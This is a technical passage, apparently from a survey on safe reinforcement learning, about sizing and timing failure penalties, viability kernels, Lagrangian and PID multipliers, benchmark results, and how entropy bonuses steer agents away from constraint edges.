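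The shelf is the viability kernel, and the temptation to leave it is greatest at the edge. A robot there can drive to the far end, which takes a time $L/v$ and brings a return of $-\tau(1 - e^{-L/(v\tau)})$. Or it can fall, for a return of $\tau(1 - e^{-T_f/\tau}) - p\,e^{-T_f/\tau}$. Driving is better when $p$ exceeds

$$p^* = \tau\left(2 - e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T_f/\tau} - \tau$$

In this example the general threshold is tight, so no smaller penalty works from every state.

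With $L = 1$, $v = 0.2$ and $\tau = 1$, driving from the edge to the far end takes 5 units of time and returns −0.99. If the fall lasts for $T_f = 1$, the threshold is about 4.4. For a robot at the edge, jumping returns −1.21 with $p = 5$, so it drives to safety, but −0.84 with $p = 4$, so it jumps. A robot that starts more than about 0.32 from the edge still drives to the far end with this lower penalty, because it would have to cross too much of the shelf before it could fall. A penalty slightly below the threshold can therefore look sufficient in tests that never start near the edge.

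The penalty threshold grows quickly with the duration of the fall, from about 39 for $T_f = 3$ to about 44,000 for $T_f = 10$. Most of this growth comes from the delay before the penalty. At the moment of the decision, a penalty due after a time $T_f$ is discounted to $e^{-T_f/\tau}$ of its value, so it must be larger by a factor of $e^{T_f/\tau}$ to have the same effect. The reward for falling contributes little, since discounting keeps it below 1 however long the fall lasts.

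A more far-sighted agent sometimes needs a larger penalty. With $T_f = 1$, the threshold falls from 59 at $\tau = 0.2$ to about 4.2 near $\tau = 1.5$, then rises towards 6 because a far-sighted robot also gives full weight to the cost of the long drive to the far end.

When the penalty is above the threshold, the value function jumps at the edge of the shelf. With $p = 5$, every position on the shelf has a value of at least −0.99, and every position below it has a value under −1.2. The kernel can therefore be recovered from the value function by choosing any cutoff between these two numbers and keeping the positions with values above it.

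### A similar bound for repeated penalties

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a threshold of the same kind for an algorithm that learns a model of the dynamics and trains partly on short simulated trajectories. They treat a failed agent as stuck in its failed state, where it receives $-C$ at every step for ever. From the moment of failure this adds up to $C/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a repeated cost of 2 is equivalent to a single penalty of 20. If failure follows within $H$ steps, they require

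$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

An agent that takes a critical action receives at most $r_{\max}$ per step until it fails and $-C$ per step afterwards, while an agent that stays safe receives at least $r_{\min}$ per step forever. The inequality makes the first agent's total reward smaller than the second's.

The inequality is correct if $H$ counts steps from the critical action. The paper counts from the first state outside the kernel, one step later, so the exponent should be $H+1$. With this correction, the two thresholds agree. For rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and ten steps from leaving the kernel to failure, $C$ must exceed 2.19, which corresponds to a single penalty of 21.9. The formula of Massiani and colleagues gives 22.9, and the difference of 1 is the reward that they allow in the failed state.

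Thomas and colleagues' bound is easier to use because it needs only the range of the rewards and a guess at the horizon. Their algorithm recomputes $C$ during training from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. The other formula can give a lower result because it uses the actual lowest value in the kernel, and few tasks have a viable state from which even the best policy earns only the minimum reward forever.

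### A risk budget above zero

The equivalence depends on the constraint being strict and can fail completely if the designer permits a small amount of risk. The earlier two-state example illustrates this with a discount factor of 0.1 and a risk budget of 0.01. The safe action earns nothing, while the other earns 1 and leads to failure on the next step.

An agent that takes the failing action at step $t$ earns $\gamma^t$ and incurs a risk of $\gamma^{t+1}$. The return of every policy, however random, is therefore exactly ten times its risk, and the penalised objective is

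$$G - p\rho = (10 - p)\,\rho$$

If $p$ is below 10, the best policy has the highest possible risk and fails at once. If $p$ is above 10, the best policy never fails and earns nothing. The designer wants the policy that uses the whole budget, with a risk of 0.01 and a return of 0.1. That policy is optimal for the penalised problem only at $p = 10$, where the objective is zero for every policy. A learning algorithm run at that penalty could therefore return the desired policy, the one that never fails, or the one that fails immediately and has ten times the permitted risk.

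A penalty can enforce a budget of zero in the same example. The threshold formula gives $p^* = 10$, and every penalty above 10 makes the agent avoid the failing action.

The positive-budget result may seem to contradict strong duality, a property that constrained Markov decision processes are known to have. For each penalty $p$, the quantity

$$d(p) = \max_\pi \left[ G - p\,(\rho - 0.01) \right]$$

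is at least as large as the best return within the budget. Strong duality means that the smallest of these upper bounds equals that return. In the example, $d(p)$ is $1 - 0.09p$ up to $p = 10$ and $0.01p$ beyond it. Its minimum is 0.1, at $p = 10$, which is the best return within the budget. So strong duality holds and gives the right penalty and the right optimal value. It doesn't say which of the policies that attain $d(10)$ satisfies the constraint.

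Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every solution of a constrained problem also solves the penalised problem with the ideal weights, but that the penalised problem can have many more solutions. They expect this to be common. An unconstrained decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, while a constrained one often requires a random policy that takes risks just often enough to use up the budget. For that random policy to be optimal for the penalised problem too, a deterministic policy must do equally well on it.

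Their own example does not involve failure. An agent moves between three places and must spend at least a third of its time at each of two of them, and as much of the remaining time as possible at the third. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the task. But if the agent instead maximises a weighted sum of rewards for visiting each place, the optimal behaviour is either to stay at one of the first two places or to spend as much time as possible at the third, depending on the weights. If the weights are all equal, every policy is optimal.

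Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by adjusting the weights continually while the agent operates, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements on average over time. This works for monitoring, but in the two-state example the agent would alternate, over many episodes, between a policy that never fails and one that fails at once.

A different kind of penalty can handle a positive budget. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves, for convex problems in which some solution stays strictly under the budget, that it suffices to penalise only the excess over the budget:

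$$G - \kappa \max\{0,\; \rho - 0.01\}$$

In the two-state example, any $\kappa$ above 10 makes this largest at a risk of exactly 0.01. This exact match requires the penalty's sharp corner at the budget. If the designer squares the excess instead, the best risk is $0.01 + 5/\kappa$ for large $\kappa$, and it exceeds the budget for every finite $\kappa$. *CSPO* (2026) states that smooth penalties typically become exact only as their coefficient goes to infinity.

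However, the excess is a property of a whole policy, averaged over its random choices, and no fixed reward for failing can reproduce it, so the designer would need an algorithm that estimates the risk separately. This is unnecessary when the budget is zero. Risk is never negative, so the excess over zero is the risk itself, and a fixed penalty at each failure is already a penalty of the exact kind. In their 2025 paper, Massiani and colleagues restate the theorem as saying that discounted risk is an exact penalty function. The convex theorem does not imply this result, because it requires a policy whose risk is strictly below the budget, and no policy can have a risk below zero. The result relies instead on the bound on the time to failure.

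The zero-budget problem is also simpler because deleting every critical action from the kernel leaves an ordinary unconstrained decision process, which has a deterministic optimal policy that does not depend on where the agent starts. With a positive budget, these actions cannot all be deleted, because the agent must be able to take them sometimes.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that most work on safe reinforcement learning uses positive budgets, such as 25 in the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. They argue that catastrophic failures call for a budget of zero. The theorem covers this case, provided that zero risk is possible.

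### Random dynamics

Zero risk may be impossible when the dynamics are random. If every policy has some chance of failing from every state, values inside the kernel fall as $p$ rises, and the lower bound used in the proof no longer holds. Suppose one policy earns 100 and fails in 2 per cent of episodes, and another earns 10 and fails in 1 per cent. Ignoring discounting, the agent prefers the second when $p$ exceeds 9,000. Whether it should depends on how bad a failure is, which cannot be settled by a threshold theorem. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm optimality when some risk is unavoidable.

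Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, avoid the problem by changing the definition of safety. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of failure as low as possible, even if that is not zero. For tasks without discounting that end in either a goal or a failed state, they give a sufficient penalty of

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of an episode, and $C$, the controllability, is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of ending safely. (This $C$ is not the repeated cost above.) A riskier policy can gain at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ in reward, so the penalty multiplied by the difference in risk must outweigh this gain. If two policies differ in risk by only 0.1 per cent, the penalty must be a thousand times the possible gain. An agent trained with such a penalty will give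 up any amount of reward for the smallest available reduction in risk, which may not be what the designer wants.

The case of bounded noise lies in between. With finitely many states and independent random disturbances, each with probability at least $q$ at every step, a short argument confirms the expectation of Massiani and colleagues that their theorem carries over to the robust kernel. Inside the robust kernel, the agent can still avoid the penalty with certainty, so the floor remains. Outside it, for every action some disturbance brings the agent closer to failure. If at most $K$ such disturbances in a row lead to failure, the agent fails within $K$ steps with probability at least $q^K$. A sufficient penalty, for rewards whose maximum is not negative, is then

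$$p > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{(1-\gamma)\,(\gamma q)^{K+1}}$$

The threshold is finite but can be very large. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $K = 10$, it is 32 if the harmful disturbance is certain and about 3 trillion if it has a probability of 0.1. This is a worst case, in which the pendulum falls only after an unbroken run of harmful gusts, but it shows that rare disturbances weaken a penalty just as discounting does.

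Thomas and colleagues also outline an extension to random dynamics, in which the agent may take actions whose risk of eventual failure is below a tolerated level. A large penalty can separate these actions from the rest only if the rest are clearly riskier, even after discounting. The assumptions in the outline do not guarantee this gap in risk.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) considers random dynamics with an adversarial disturbance. It replaces a fixed penalty with a separate, learned safety value, which caps the task value that the agent can accumulate.

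### Smooth dynamics

The assumption that failure follows within a bounded time conflicts with the continuous-time models with Lipschitz dynamics that are common in control theory. In these models, the velocity changes at most in proportion to the change in state, so two trajectories that start very close together stay close for a long time. A state just outside the kernel can therefore take arbitrarily long to fail.

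The pendulum is an example. If it starts at rest at the last angle the motor can hold, it stays there, but slightly beyond that angle it starts to fall, very slowly. With the usual constants, each time the distance beyond that angle is made ten times smaller, the fall is delayed by about 0.6 seconds. The time to failure therefore has no upper bound, and the threshold formula gives no finite penalty. The value function of such a system is continuous across the kernel's boundary, with no jump like the one in the shelf example, and the zeroth-order condition cannot hold. Massiani and colleagues leave open what conditions would replace it.

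They argue that the conflict comes more from the models than from real machines. A standard linear model of walking predicts that from some states a robot is bound to fall but takes infinitely many steps to do so, which nobody observes. Computations with the same and similar models suggest that a walker that can avoid falling can come to a stop within two steps. Similarly, the equation for a honeybee's landing approach predicts that it slows down so much that it never touches down, but real bees land because their extended legs reach the surface first. Nor does a real pendulum stay a billionth of a degree past its limit for long. A simulation on a finite grid satisfies the assumption automatically, though a finer grid may allow longer times to failure and so require a larger penalty.

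### Neural networks

The proof also requires exact values. It relies on the value of a state inside the kernel being independent of what happens outside. A neural network's estimates lack this independence because those for neighbouring states depend on the same parameters. If the true value is −1 on one side of the boundary and −10,000 on the other, a network that fits a smooth curve through the jump will give some viable states very low values, and the agent will avoid them. The network may also overestimate the values of some unviable states. According to Massiani and colleagues, it is an open question whether any finite penalty guarantees safety and optimality in this case.

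The evidence from deep reinforcement learning is mixed. Wagner and colleagues report that methods with penalty multipliers often produce unsafe policies when the multiplier is small and overly cautious policies that hardly complete the task when it is large. *CSPO* attributes the caution partly to the higher variance that large coefficients cause in the gradient estimates. In the experiments of Thomas and colleagues, a larger $C$ substantially reduced failures during training but slowed learning. But Massiani and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by Ray, Achiam and Amodei in which penalty methods found useful policies that satisfied the constraints, and outperformed a specialised constrained algorithm.

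These findings are consistent with the theorem, which describes the optimal policy and not how an algorithm learns it. But they mean that one can rely on larger penalties doing no harm only when one can compute the value function exactly. Massiani and colleagues expect that, with a neural network, the best penalty is the smallest one that is still large enough.

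## Choosing the size and timing of the penalty

Designers can seldom evaluate the threshold formula, but they can change two of the things that make the threshold high: what the task reward encourages and how soon the penalty follows a critical action. These are worth adjusting before searching for a penalty size.

### How the task reward moves the threshold

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues compute the required penalty for a simplified satellite. Its state is its distance from a planet and its radial velocity, and a thruster pushes it inward or outward. It fails if it crashes (distance 1 or less) or leaves radio range (distance 15 or more). The task is to settle at distance 10, where it can stay without thrust. They solve the problem on a grid of 401 by 301 states, with one-second steps and a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.6$, which gives little weight to rewards more than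 a few steps ahead. All three rewards below are meant to bring the satellite to the same place.

| Task reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at rest at distance 10, 0 elsewhere | any positive number |
| 1 between distances 9 and 11, whatever the velocity | 111 |
| −1 at a speed of 2 or more, and minus the squared thrust at all times | 136 |

A satellite receives the first reward only if it succeeds. Failure is unavoidable from every state outside the kernel, so any failure penalty, however small, gives those states negative value. The second reward also goes to a satellite that passes distance 10 too fast to stop, which makes some of those states attractive. The third reward is negative for a fast satellite inside the kernel until it has slowed down, and failing also ends these negative rewards.

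The penalties are large because of the discount factor. Some doomed satellites last about ten steps, and a penalty of 111 that arrives ten steps later is worth only 0.67 when the decision is made. With the second reward, the general formula would require an even larger penalty, of several hundred, because it assumes that a doomed satellite receives a reward at every step.

Massiani and colleagues conclude from this that adding reward inside the kernel, or reducing it outside, never raises the threshold and may lower it. A designer who doesn't know the kernel usually knows some states that are certainly in it, and can restrict the reward to those. For the satellite, that means rewarding low speed as well as the right distance.

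Many robot simulators also give an "alive bonus", a constant reward $b$ for every step before failure. A safe policy collects $b/(1-\gamma)$ in total, and a policy that fails at step $t$ collects $\gamma^t b/(1-\gamma)$ less. The bonus therefore has the same effect as a failure penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 per step is equivalent to a penalty of 100, and a reward of $-1$ per step cancels 100 units of penalty. Thomas and colleagues removed the bonus from their simulated robots so that the task reward would not already contain the safety objective.

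### Penalising before the crash

The penalty can be applied long before the failure occurs. Massiani and colleagues (2025) allow any failure signal $c(x,a) \ge 0$ that is a dynamic indicator of the failure set, meaning that, from every state in the kernel, the expected discounted sum of $c$ is positive exactly when the policy is unsafe. The signal must therefore be zero along every safe trajectory and positive at some point on every trajectory that leaves the kernel.

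Signalling failure earlier can greatly reduce the penalty needed. In the earlier case with $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to 50 steps to failure, a penalty at the crash has to exceed 2,147. If the signal instead comes at the first state outside the kernel, a penalty of 11 is enough when the episode continues, and 2.1 is enough when it ends there. Each step earlier multiplies the threshold by $\gamma$. Massiani and colleagues see this as a new reason for the engineers' advice to "fail fast", which here means penalising the earlier of two doomed states on the same path.

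Detecting the first unviable state would require the viability kernel, but simple physics can give a useful signal. The pendulum's motor cannot hold it beyond about 24 degrees. A pendulum that is past that angle and not moving back towards upright must fall, and every fall passes through such a state, so "past 24 degrees and not returning" is a dynamic indicator. It triggers immediately for a pendulum at rest just past the limit, which may take a long time to reach 90 degrees.

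An angle past 24 degrees would not qualify on its own, because a pendulum at 30 degrees may be swinging back fast enough to recover. With that signal, the agent would learn to avoid some viable states. This may be acceptable as a safety margin, but it differs from the constraint the designer wrote down.

Where no such rule is available, an algorithm can learn to estimate the risk of failure in advance. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran, 2024) trains a second critic to estimate the discounted probability of a future failure. It keeps a penalty at the failure, sized by the formula of Thomas and colleagues, and reduces any positive task reward in proportion to the estimated risk. In seven simulated robot tasks, the method had considerably fewer violations than six other methods, with similar or higher returns.

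However, the method can change the task because it multiplies negative rewards by the estimated risk. A penalty for energy use, for example, disappears wherever the estimated risk is zero. The estimate also depends on the current policy, so early in training it is high even in viable states, because the agent still makes mistakes there.

### A first value and a sweep

With the reward and the signal settled, the designer can find a penalty as follows.

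1. Record the lowest and highest task reward in some early, exploratory episodes.
2. Guess the longest delay $H$, in steps, between the point of no return and the failure signal. For a car, Thomas and colleagues point out, the time it takes to stop is an upper bound on how far ahead the agent must look. They tried 5 and 10 steps for their robots and kept 10.
3. Compute a starting value from their bound, converted to a single penalty and with the exponent corrected as before:

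$$p_0 = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H+1}} - r_{\max}\right)$$

4. Train with this value and with several others, spaced by factors of about three.
5. Test each finished policy without exploration noise, including from starts close to the edge of the kernel, and keep the smallest penalty at which failures disappear.

Overestimating the delay does little harm when $\gamma$ is close to 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, doubling $H$ from 10 to 20 raises $p_0$ from 12 to 23 with $\gamma = 0.99$, but from 22 to 81 with $\gamma = 0.9$. The sweep should use the temperature of the final run, since an entropy bonus raises the penalty needed.

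*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for such a sweep. It tests eight values from 0.3 to 1,000 and finds the largest value up to which the average return stays above 75 per cent of the unpenalised return. Among the values up to that limit whose return is not clearly below the unpenalised one, it then picks the value with the fewest violations. This gave 0.3 in one navigation task and 1 in another. The rule puts protecting the return ahead of reducing violations, which suits a constraint with a budget, but the order has to be reversed for a constraint that must never fail.

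### What the training curves show

The designer should plot the task return without the penalty, alongside the failure rate and the episode length, because a single curve of penalised return does not show the trade-offs among them.

If the penalty is too small, the agent fails because failing gives it a higher return than staying safe. Its task return climbs and levels off, its episodes are often short, and its failure rate settles above zero however long training continues. If the agent is merely undertrained, its failure rate is still falling. Nangue Tasse and colleagues saw the first pattern in a navigation task where hitting a hazard ended the episode with a reward of −1. The standard algorithms they tested reached high returns in short episodes that often ended in a collision.

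If the penalty is too large, the agent typically stops exploring or the critic becomes unstable. When the agent stops exploring, failures vanish early, episodes run to the time limit, and the return stays near what an idle agent would earn. The critic becomes unstable because the penalty is much larger than the differences in value it must learn. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, all values inside the kernel lie between 0 and 100. With a failure penalty of 10,000, an error of 1 per cent in the value of a failed state is as large as the whole range that separates good behaviour from bad, so the problem is ill-conditioned. In the training curves, the critic's loss jumps whenever a batch contains a failure, and the return may collapse and recover.

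An agent may be idle because the penalty is too large or because the task is dangerous. Retraining with a third of the penalty can distinguish the two. If the return rises and failures stay at zero, the first penalty was too large.

### When some failure is unavoidable

Sometimes the failure rate stays above zero at every penalty because random dynamics make some failures unavoidable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues proposed the Minmax penalty described earlier, $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})D/C$, to make failure as unlikely as possible in such cases. Here $D$ is the longest expected episode and $C$ is the controllability. Taken literally, the definition makes $C$ zero whenever two different policies are equally safe, so it makes sense only for policies that differ in risk.

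A smaller penalty is sometimes enough, although they also state that any smaller penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, whatever the task reward. For example, if a safe goal worth 1 and a hazard worth 0 are both one step away, the agent chooses the goal with no penalty, while the formula gives a penalty of 1.

Since $D$ and $C$ depend on all possible policies, nobody can measure them directly in a realistic task. The algorithm instead keeps the lowest and highest value estimates that the critic has produced so far, and sets the penalty to

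$$p = \max\{-R_{\min},\; V_{\max} - V_{\min}\}$$

The penalty $p$ starts at zero, and the agent receives $-p$ in place of the reward whenever it enters an unsafe state. The estimate of $p$ treats $C$ as 1, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues justify for deterministic tasks. In stochastic tasks, they rely on the penalty growing with each failure. Suppose $V_{\max} = 5$ and $V_{\min} = -5$, so the penalty, $V_{\max} - V_{\min}$, is 10. After a few failures, the value of the state just before the hazard approaches $-10$, which becomes the new $V_{\min}$ and raises the penalty to 15. The rule doesn't limit this growth while the agent keeps visiting states from which failure is almost certain. The theory behind the estimate also assumes no discounting, so it doesn't correct for a penalty that arrives late.

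Their experiments support the estimate in small and medium-sized tasks. In a grid world with lava, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced at random, they compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5. Small penalties gave unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. It also grew as they made the moves more random. In the navigation task with fatal hazards, they added the estimate to TRPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Over ten runs, the modified algorithm failed far less often than plain TRPO or two constrained algorithms with a budget of zero. Its return was lower, partly because the task rewards moving straight towards the goal and the safer agent takes detours.

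### Adjusting the penalty during training

The Minmax estimate is one way to let the algorithm find the penalty. The more common way is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which takes the place of $p$ and changes after each round of training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* explains the idea with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed fine, reckless driving may be profitable. The alternative is to fix the acceptable collision rate and raise the fine until the car meets it. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation of a software library, gives the update as

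$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_k - d)\}$$

where $J_k$ is the measured cost of the current policy, $d$ the budget and $\eta$ a learning rate.

The multiplier tends to overshoot because it reacts to violations that have already happened. In the earlier two-state example, $\lambda$ rises by $0.09\eta$ in each round below the critical value of 10 and falls by $0.01\eta$ in each round above it. If the agent finds the best policy each time, it therefore fails immediately in one round out of ten and never fails in the other nine.

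Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat this as a problem of control engineering. The classic update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. They add a term proportional to the current error and another for a cost that is rising:

$$\lambda_k = \max\{0,\; K_P\,(J_k - d) + K_I\, I_k + K_D \max(0,\, J_k - J_{k-1})\}$$

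Here $I_k$ is the running sum of the errors, kept at or above zero, and the designer tunes the three constants $K$. The proportional term damps the oscillation, and the last term reacts before the cost exceeds the budget.

With a budget of zero, the classic update can only raise $\lambda$, because costs are never negative, and $\lambda$ stops rising when failures stop. The update then serves as an automatic search for a fixed penalty large enough to prevent failures. But if random exploration keeps causing occasional failures, $\lambda$ never stops rising. A designer can avoid this by freezing $\lambda$ once the policy no longer fails in tests without exploration.

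A fixed penalty works with any standard algorithm, keeps the objective constant while the agent learns, and is supported by the threshold theorem when the budget is zero. Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can tell before training which behaviour a given penalty will produce, and that even a penalty that leads to a safe final policy does not limit failures during training. A multiplier only partly addresses the first objection, since the designer must still choose its starting value and learning rate. According to OmniSafe, values that are too large can lead to low reward, and values that are too small can lead to violations. A multiplier also does not prevent failures during training, because it rises only in response to them.

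### Comparisons with constrained algorithms

Ray and colleagues introduced the Safety Gym benchmark in 2019. In it, three simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. They trained five algorithms on 18 tasks, with three random seeds each. PPO and TRPO had no mechanism for avoiding the hazards. Two more algorithms were versions of these with a Lagrange multiplier added, and the fifth, CPO, solved a constrained problem at every update. The table gives the results relative to PPO.

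| Algorithm | Return | Cost above budget | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods came close to meeting the budget but lost most of the return, while CPO kept the return but violated the constraint. Massiani and colleagues cite this benchmark in favour of penalties. However, its penalties were all adaptive and its budget allowed some cost, so it does not test a fixed penalty for a constraint that must never be violated.

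Thomas and colleagues come closer to that test. On four simulated robots, with five seeds each, their computed penalty gave returns similar to or better than those of four constrained algorithms, with far fewer failures. But their agent also learned a model of the dynamics and the others did not, so the difference cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

Later work on multipliers has mostly tried to make them steadier, with mixed results. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between the classic and PID updates, even after much tuning. In one driving task, the PID version had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7), but the worst 1 per cent of its episodes had costs of 83 or more, against 64 for the classic version. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) found that results across eight tasks were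 highly sensitive to the value of a fixed multiplier. Automatic updates could match the best fixed value and sometimes beat it, but they oscillated, and PID control reduced the oscillation only with careful tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances in the training process itself, and shows that the classic and PID updates are special cases of its rule.

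Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, replace the multiplier with a penalty that starts before the policy exceeds its budget. Let $g$ be the expected cost minus the budget, so that $g$ is negative while the policy is within it. Their method, PCPO, subtracts a barrier term whose slope is

$$\begin{cases} -\dfrac{1}{\tau g} & \text{if } g \le -1/\tau^2 \\[2mm] \tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

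where $\tau$ is a constant that the designer sets. The slope plays the part of the multiplier. With $\tau = 10$ it is 0.1 when the policy is 1 unit under budget, 1 at a distance of 0.1, and 10 from a distance of 0.01 onwards. PCPO also pays a small bonus for exploring actions that strongly affect the cost when the policy is near the budget. Its penalty is early in a different sense from a dynamic indicator. It responds to an average cost that approaches the budget, and a dynamic indicator responds to a single trajectory that has left the kernel.

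Yang and colleagues tested PCPO on four walking and running robots under a speed limit, with six seeds, and compared it with six other algorithms. They set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The table compares PCPO with TRPO plus a multiplier, and the ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Robot (budget) | PCPO return | PCPO cost | TRPO with multiplier: return | TRPO with multiplier: cost |
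|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1342 ± 59 | 239 ± 3 | 1307 ± 164 | 259 ± 40 |
| Walker (333) | 3572 ± 271 | 313 ± 18 | 2785 ± 543 | 295 ± 61 |
| Ant (465) | 3752 ± 228 | 449 ± 8 | 3444 ± 374 | 467 ± 110 |
| HalfCheetah (450) | 3747 ± 167 | 432 ± 16 | 3303 ± 1634 | 515 ± 294 |

PCPO's average cost was within the budget on all four robots, and on each it had the highest return of the algorithms that met the budget. Its costs also varied much less between seeds than the multiplier method's.

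These budgets permit hundreds of units of cost per episode, which is reasonable for enforcing a speed limit but not for preventing falls. With a budget of zero, $g$ equals the cost and can never be negative, so the barrier cannot take effect before the limit is reached. Its slope is then always $\tau$, and apart from the exploration bonus, PCPO becomes a fixed penalty of size $\tau$.

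## Why an entropy bonus favours states with many viable actions

A failure penalty stops the agent from failing but gives it no reason to keep away from the edge of the viability kernel. An entropy bonus can give it one. To study this effect separately from the penalty, suppose for now that the constraint is hard, so the agent cannot take critical actions at all. Let $n(x)$ be the number of viable actions in state $x$. A safe policy can spread its probability over these actions only, so its entropy has an upper bound:

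$$\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid x)) \le \ln n(x)$$

State 3 of the spaceship example has only one viable action, so the bound is zero and a safe policy receives no entropy bonus there.

The agent maximises the discounted sum of entropies over all future steps, so a state with few viable actions also lowers the value of the states that lead to it. Massiani and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper that the constraint therefore spreads backwards along trajectories. Two steps from the edge of the kernel, every action may still be viable, but some lead to states with fewer viable actions, and the agent takes those actions less often. It doesn't rule them out, because that would immediately reduce its entropy. The effect weakens as the number of steps to the constrained state increases.

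### A strip beside a cliff

An invented example shows how quickly the effect fades. Number the cells of a long strip 1, 2, 3 and so on, with a cliff next to cell 1. In each cell the agent can step towards the cliff, stay, or step away. Stepping off the cliff from cell 1 is critical, so cell 1 has two viable actions and every other cell has three. There is no reward, the temperature is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The soft value $W_i$ of cell $i$ then satisfies

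$$W_i = \ln \sum_{j} \exp(\gamma W_j)$$

where the sum runs over the cells that the agent can reach by a viable action. The numerical solution gives the following policy.

| Cell | Steps towards the cliff | Stays | Steps away | Value lost because of the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not allowed | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
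| 5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

Far from the cliff, every cell has a value of $\ln 3/(1-\gamma) = 10.99$, and the last column gives the shortfall from this value. In cell 2, the agent could choose evenly among its three actions, for an entropy of 1.10, but its policy has an entropy of 1.06 because it trades some entropy for less time in cell 1.

Farther from the cliff, each additional cell of distance multiplies the loss by about 0.57. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is 0.84, so the loss extends much farther.

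Stepping away from the cliff is the most probable action in each of these cells, so the mode policy always does it, even in cell 5, where the random policy is only slightly more likely to step away than towards the cliff. Because that difference is small, a one-off reward of 0.1 for stepping towards the cliff is enough to change the mode policy's choice in cell 5, while in cell 2 it takes a reward of about 0.75.

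Physicists have found the same repulsion in random walks. In *Localization of maximal entropy random walk*, Burda, Duda and colleagues (2008) define a walk on a network that makes all paths of a given length between the same two points equally likely. This maximises the entropy of whole paths, whereas an ordinary random walk, which picks each neighbour with equal probability, maximises only the entropy of the next step. They remove a small fraction of the links from a square grid. Each missing link takes away a move, just as the hard constraint takes away a critical action. In the long run, an ordinary walker visits a node missing one link three quarters as often as an intact one. If the grid is large enough, the maximum-entropy walker stays almost entirely inside the largest roughly circular region with no missing links.

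This walk has no discounting. Burda, Duda and colleagues (2010), in *The various facets of random walk entropy*, compare nodes with few neighbours to repulsive impurities and find that their effect generally extends over the whole system. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss likewise extends over the whole strip, because the factor by which it shrinks from cell to cell approaches 1.

### A room and a ledge

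Rewards can work against this repulsion. In another invented example, the agent stands in a doorway and chooses once between an open room and a ledge. In the room all four actions are viable and lead back to the room, and the reward is 0. On the ledge two of the four actions are viable and lead back to the ledge, with a reward of 1 per step. The other two are critical. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the soft values are

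$$V_{\text{room}} = \frac{\alpha \ln 4}{1-\gamma} = 13.86\,\alpha, \qquad V_{\text{ledge}} = \frac{1 + \alpha \ln 2}{1-\gamma} = 10 + 6.93\,\alpha$$

The ledge and the room have equal value at $\alpha = 1/\ln 2 \approx 1.44$. Below this temperature the agent prefers the ledge, and above it the room. The discount factor cancels out because each place offers a constant amount per step. The random policy's probability of choosing the ledge falls gradually, from 0.94 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.15 at $\alpha = 2$, while the mode policy switches completely at 1.44.

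Suppose that, after training, a uniformly random action replaces the chosen one in 10 per cent of steps. On the ledge, half of these random actions are critical, so the agent fails with probability 0.05 at each step. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent, on the ledge and 100 per cent in the room. An agent trained at a temperature above 1.44 therefore chooses the room, which is safe under this noise, even though its training included no noise.

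However, the temperature at which the agent switches away from the ledge does not depend on the noise. If the reward on the ledge were 10 per step, the agent would prefer the ledge up to $\alpha = 14.4$, even though it would be no safer there. The temperature therefore can't be interpreted as a level of caution until the designer has fixed the scale of the rewards.

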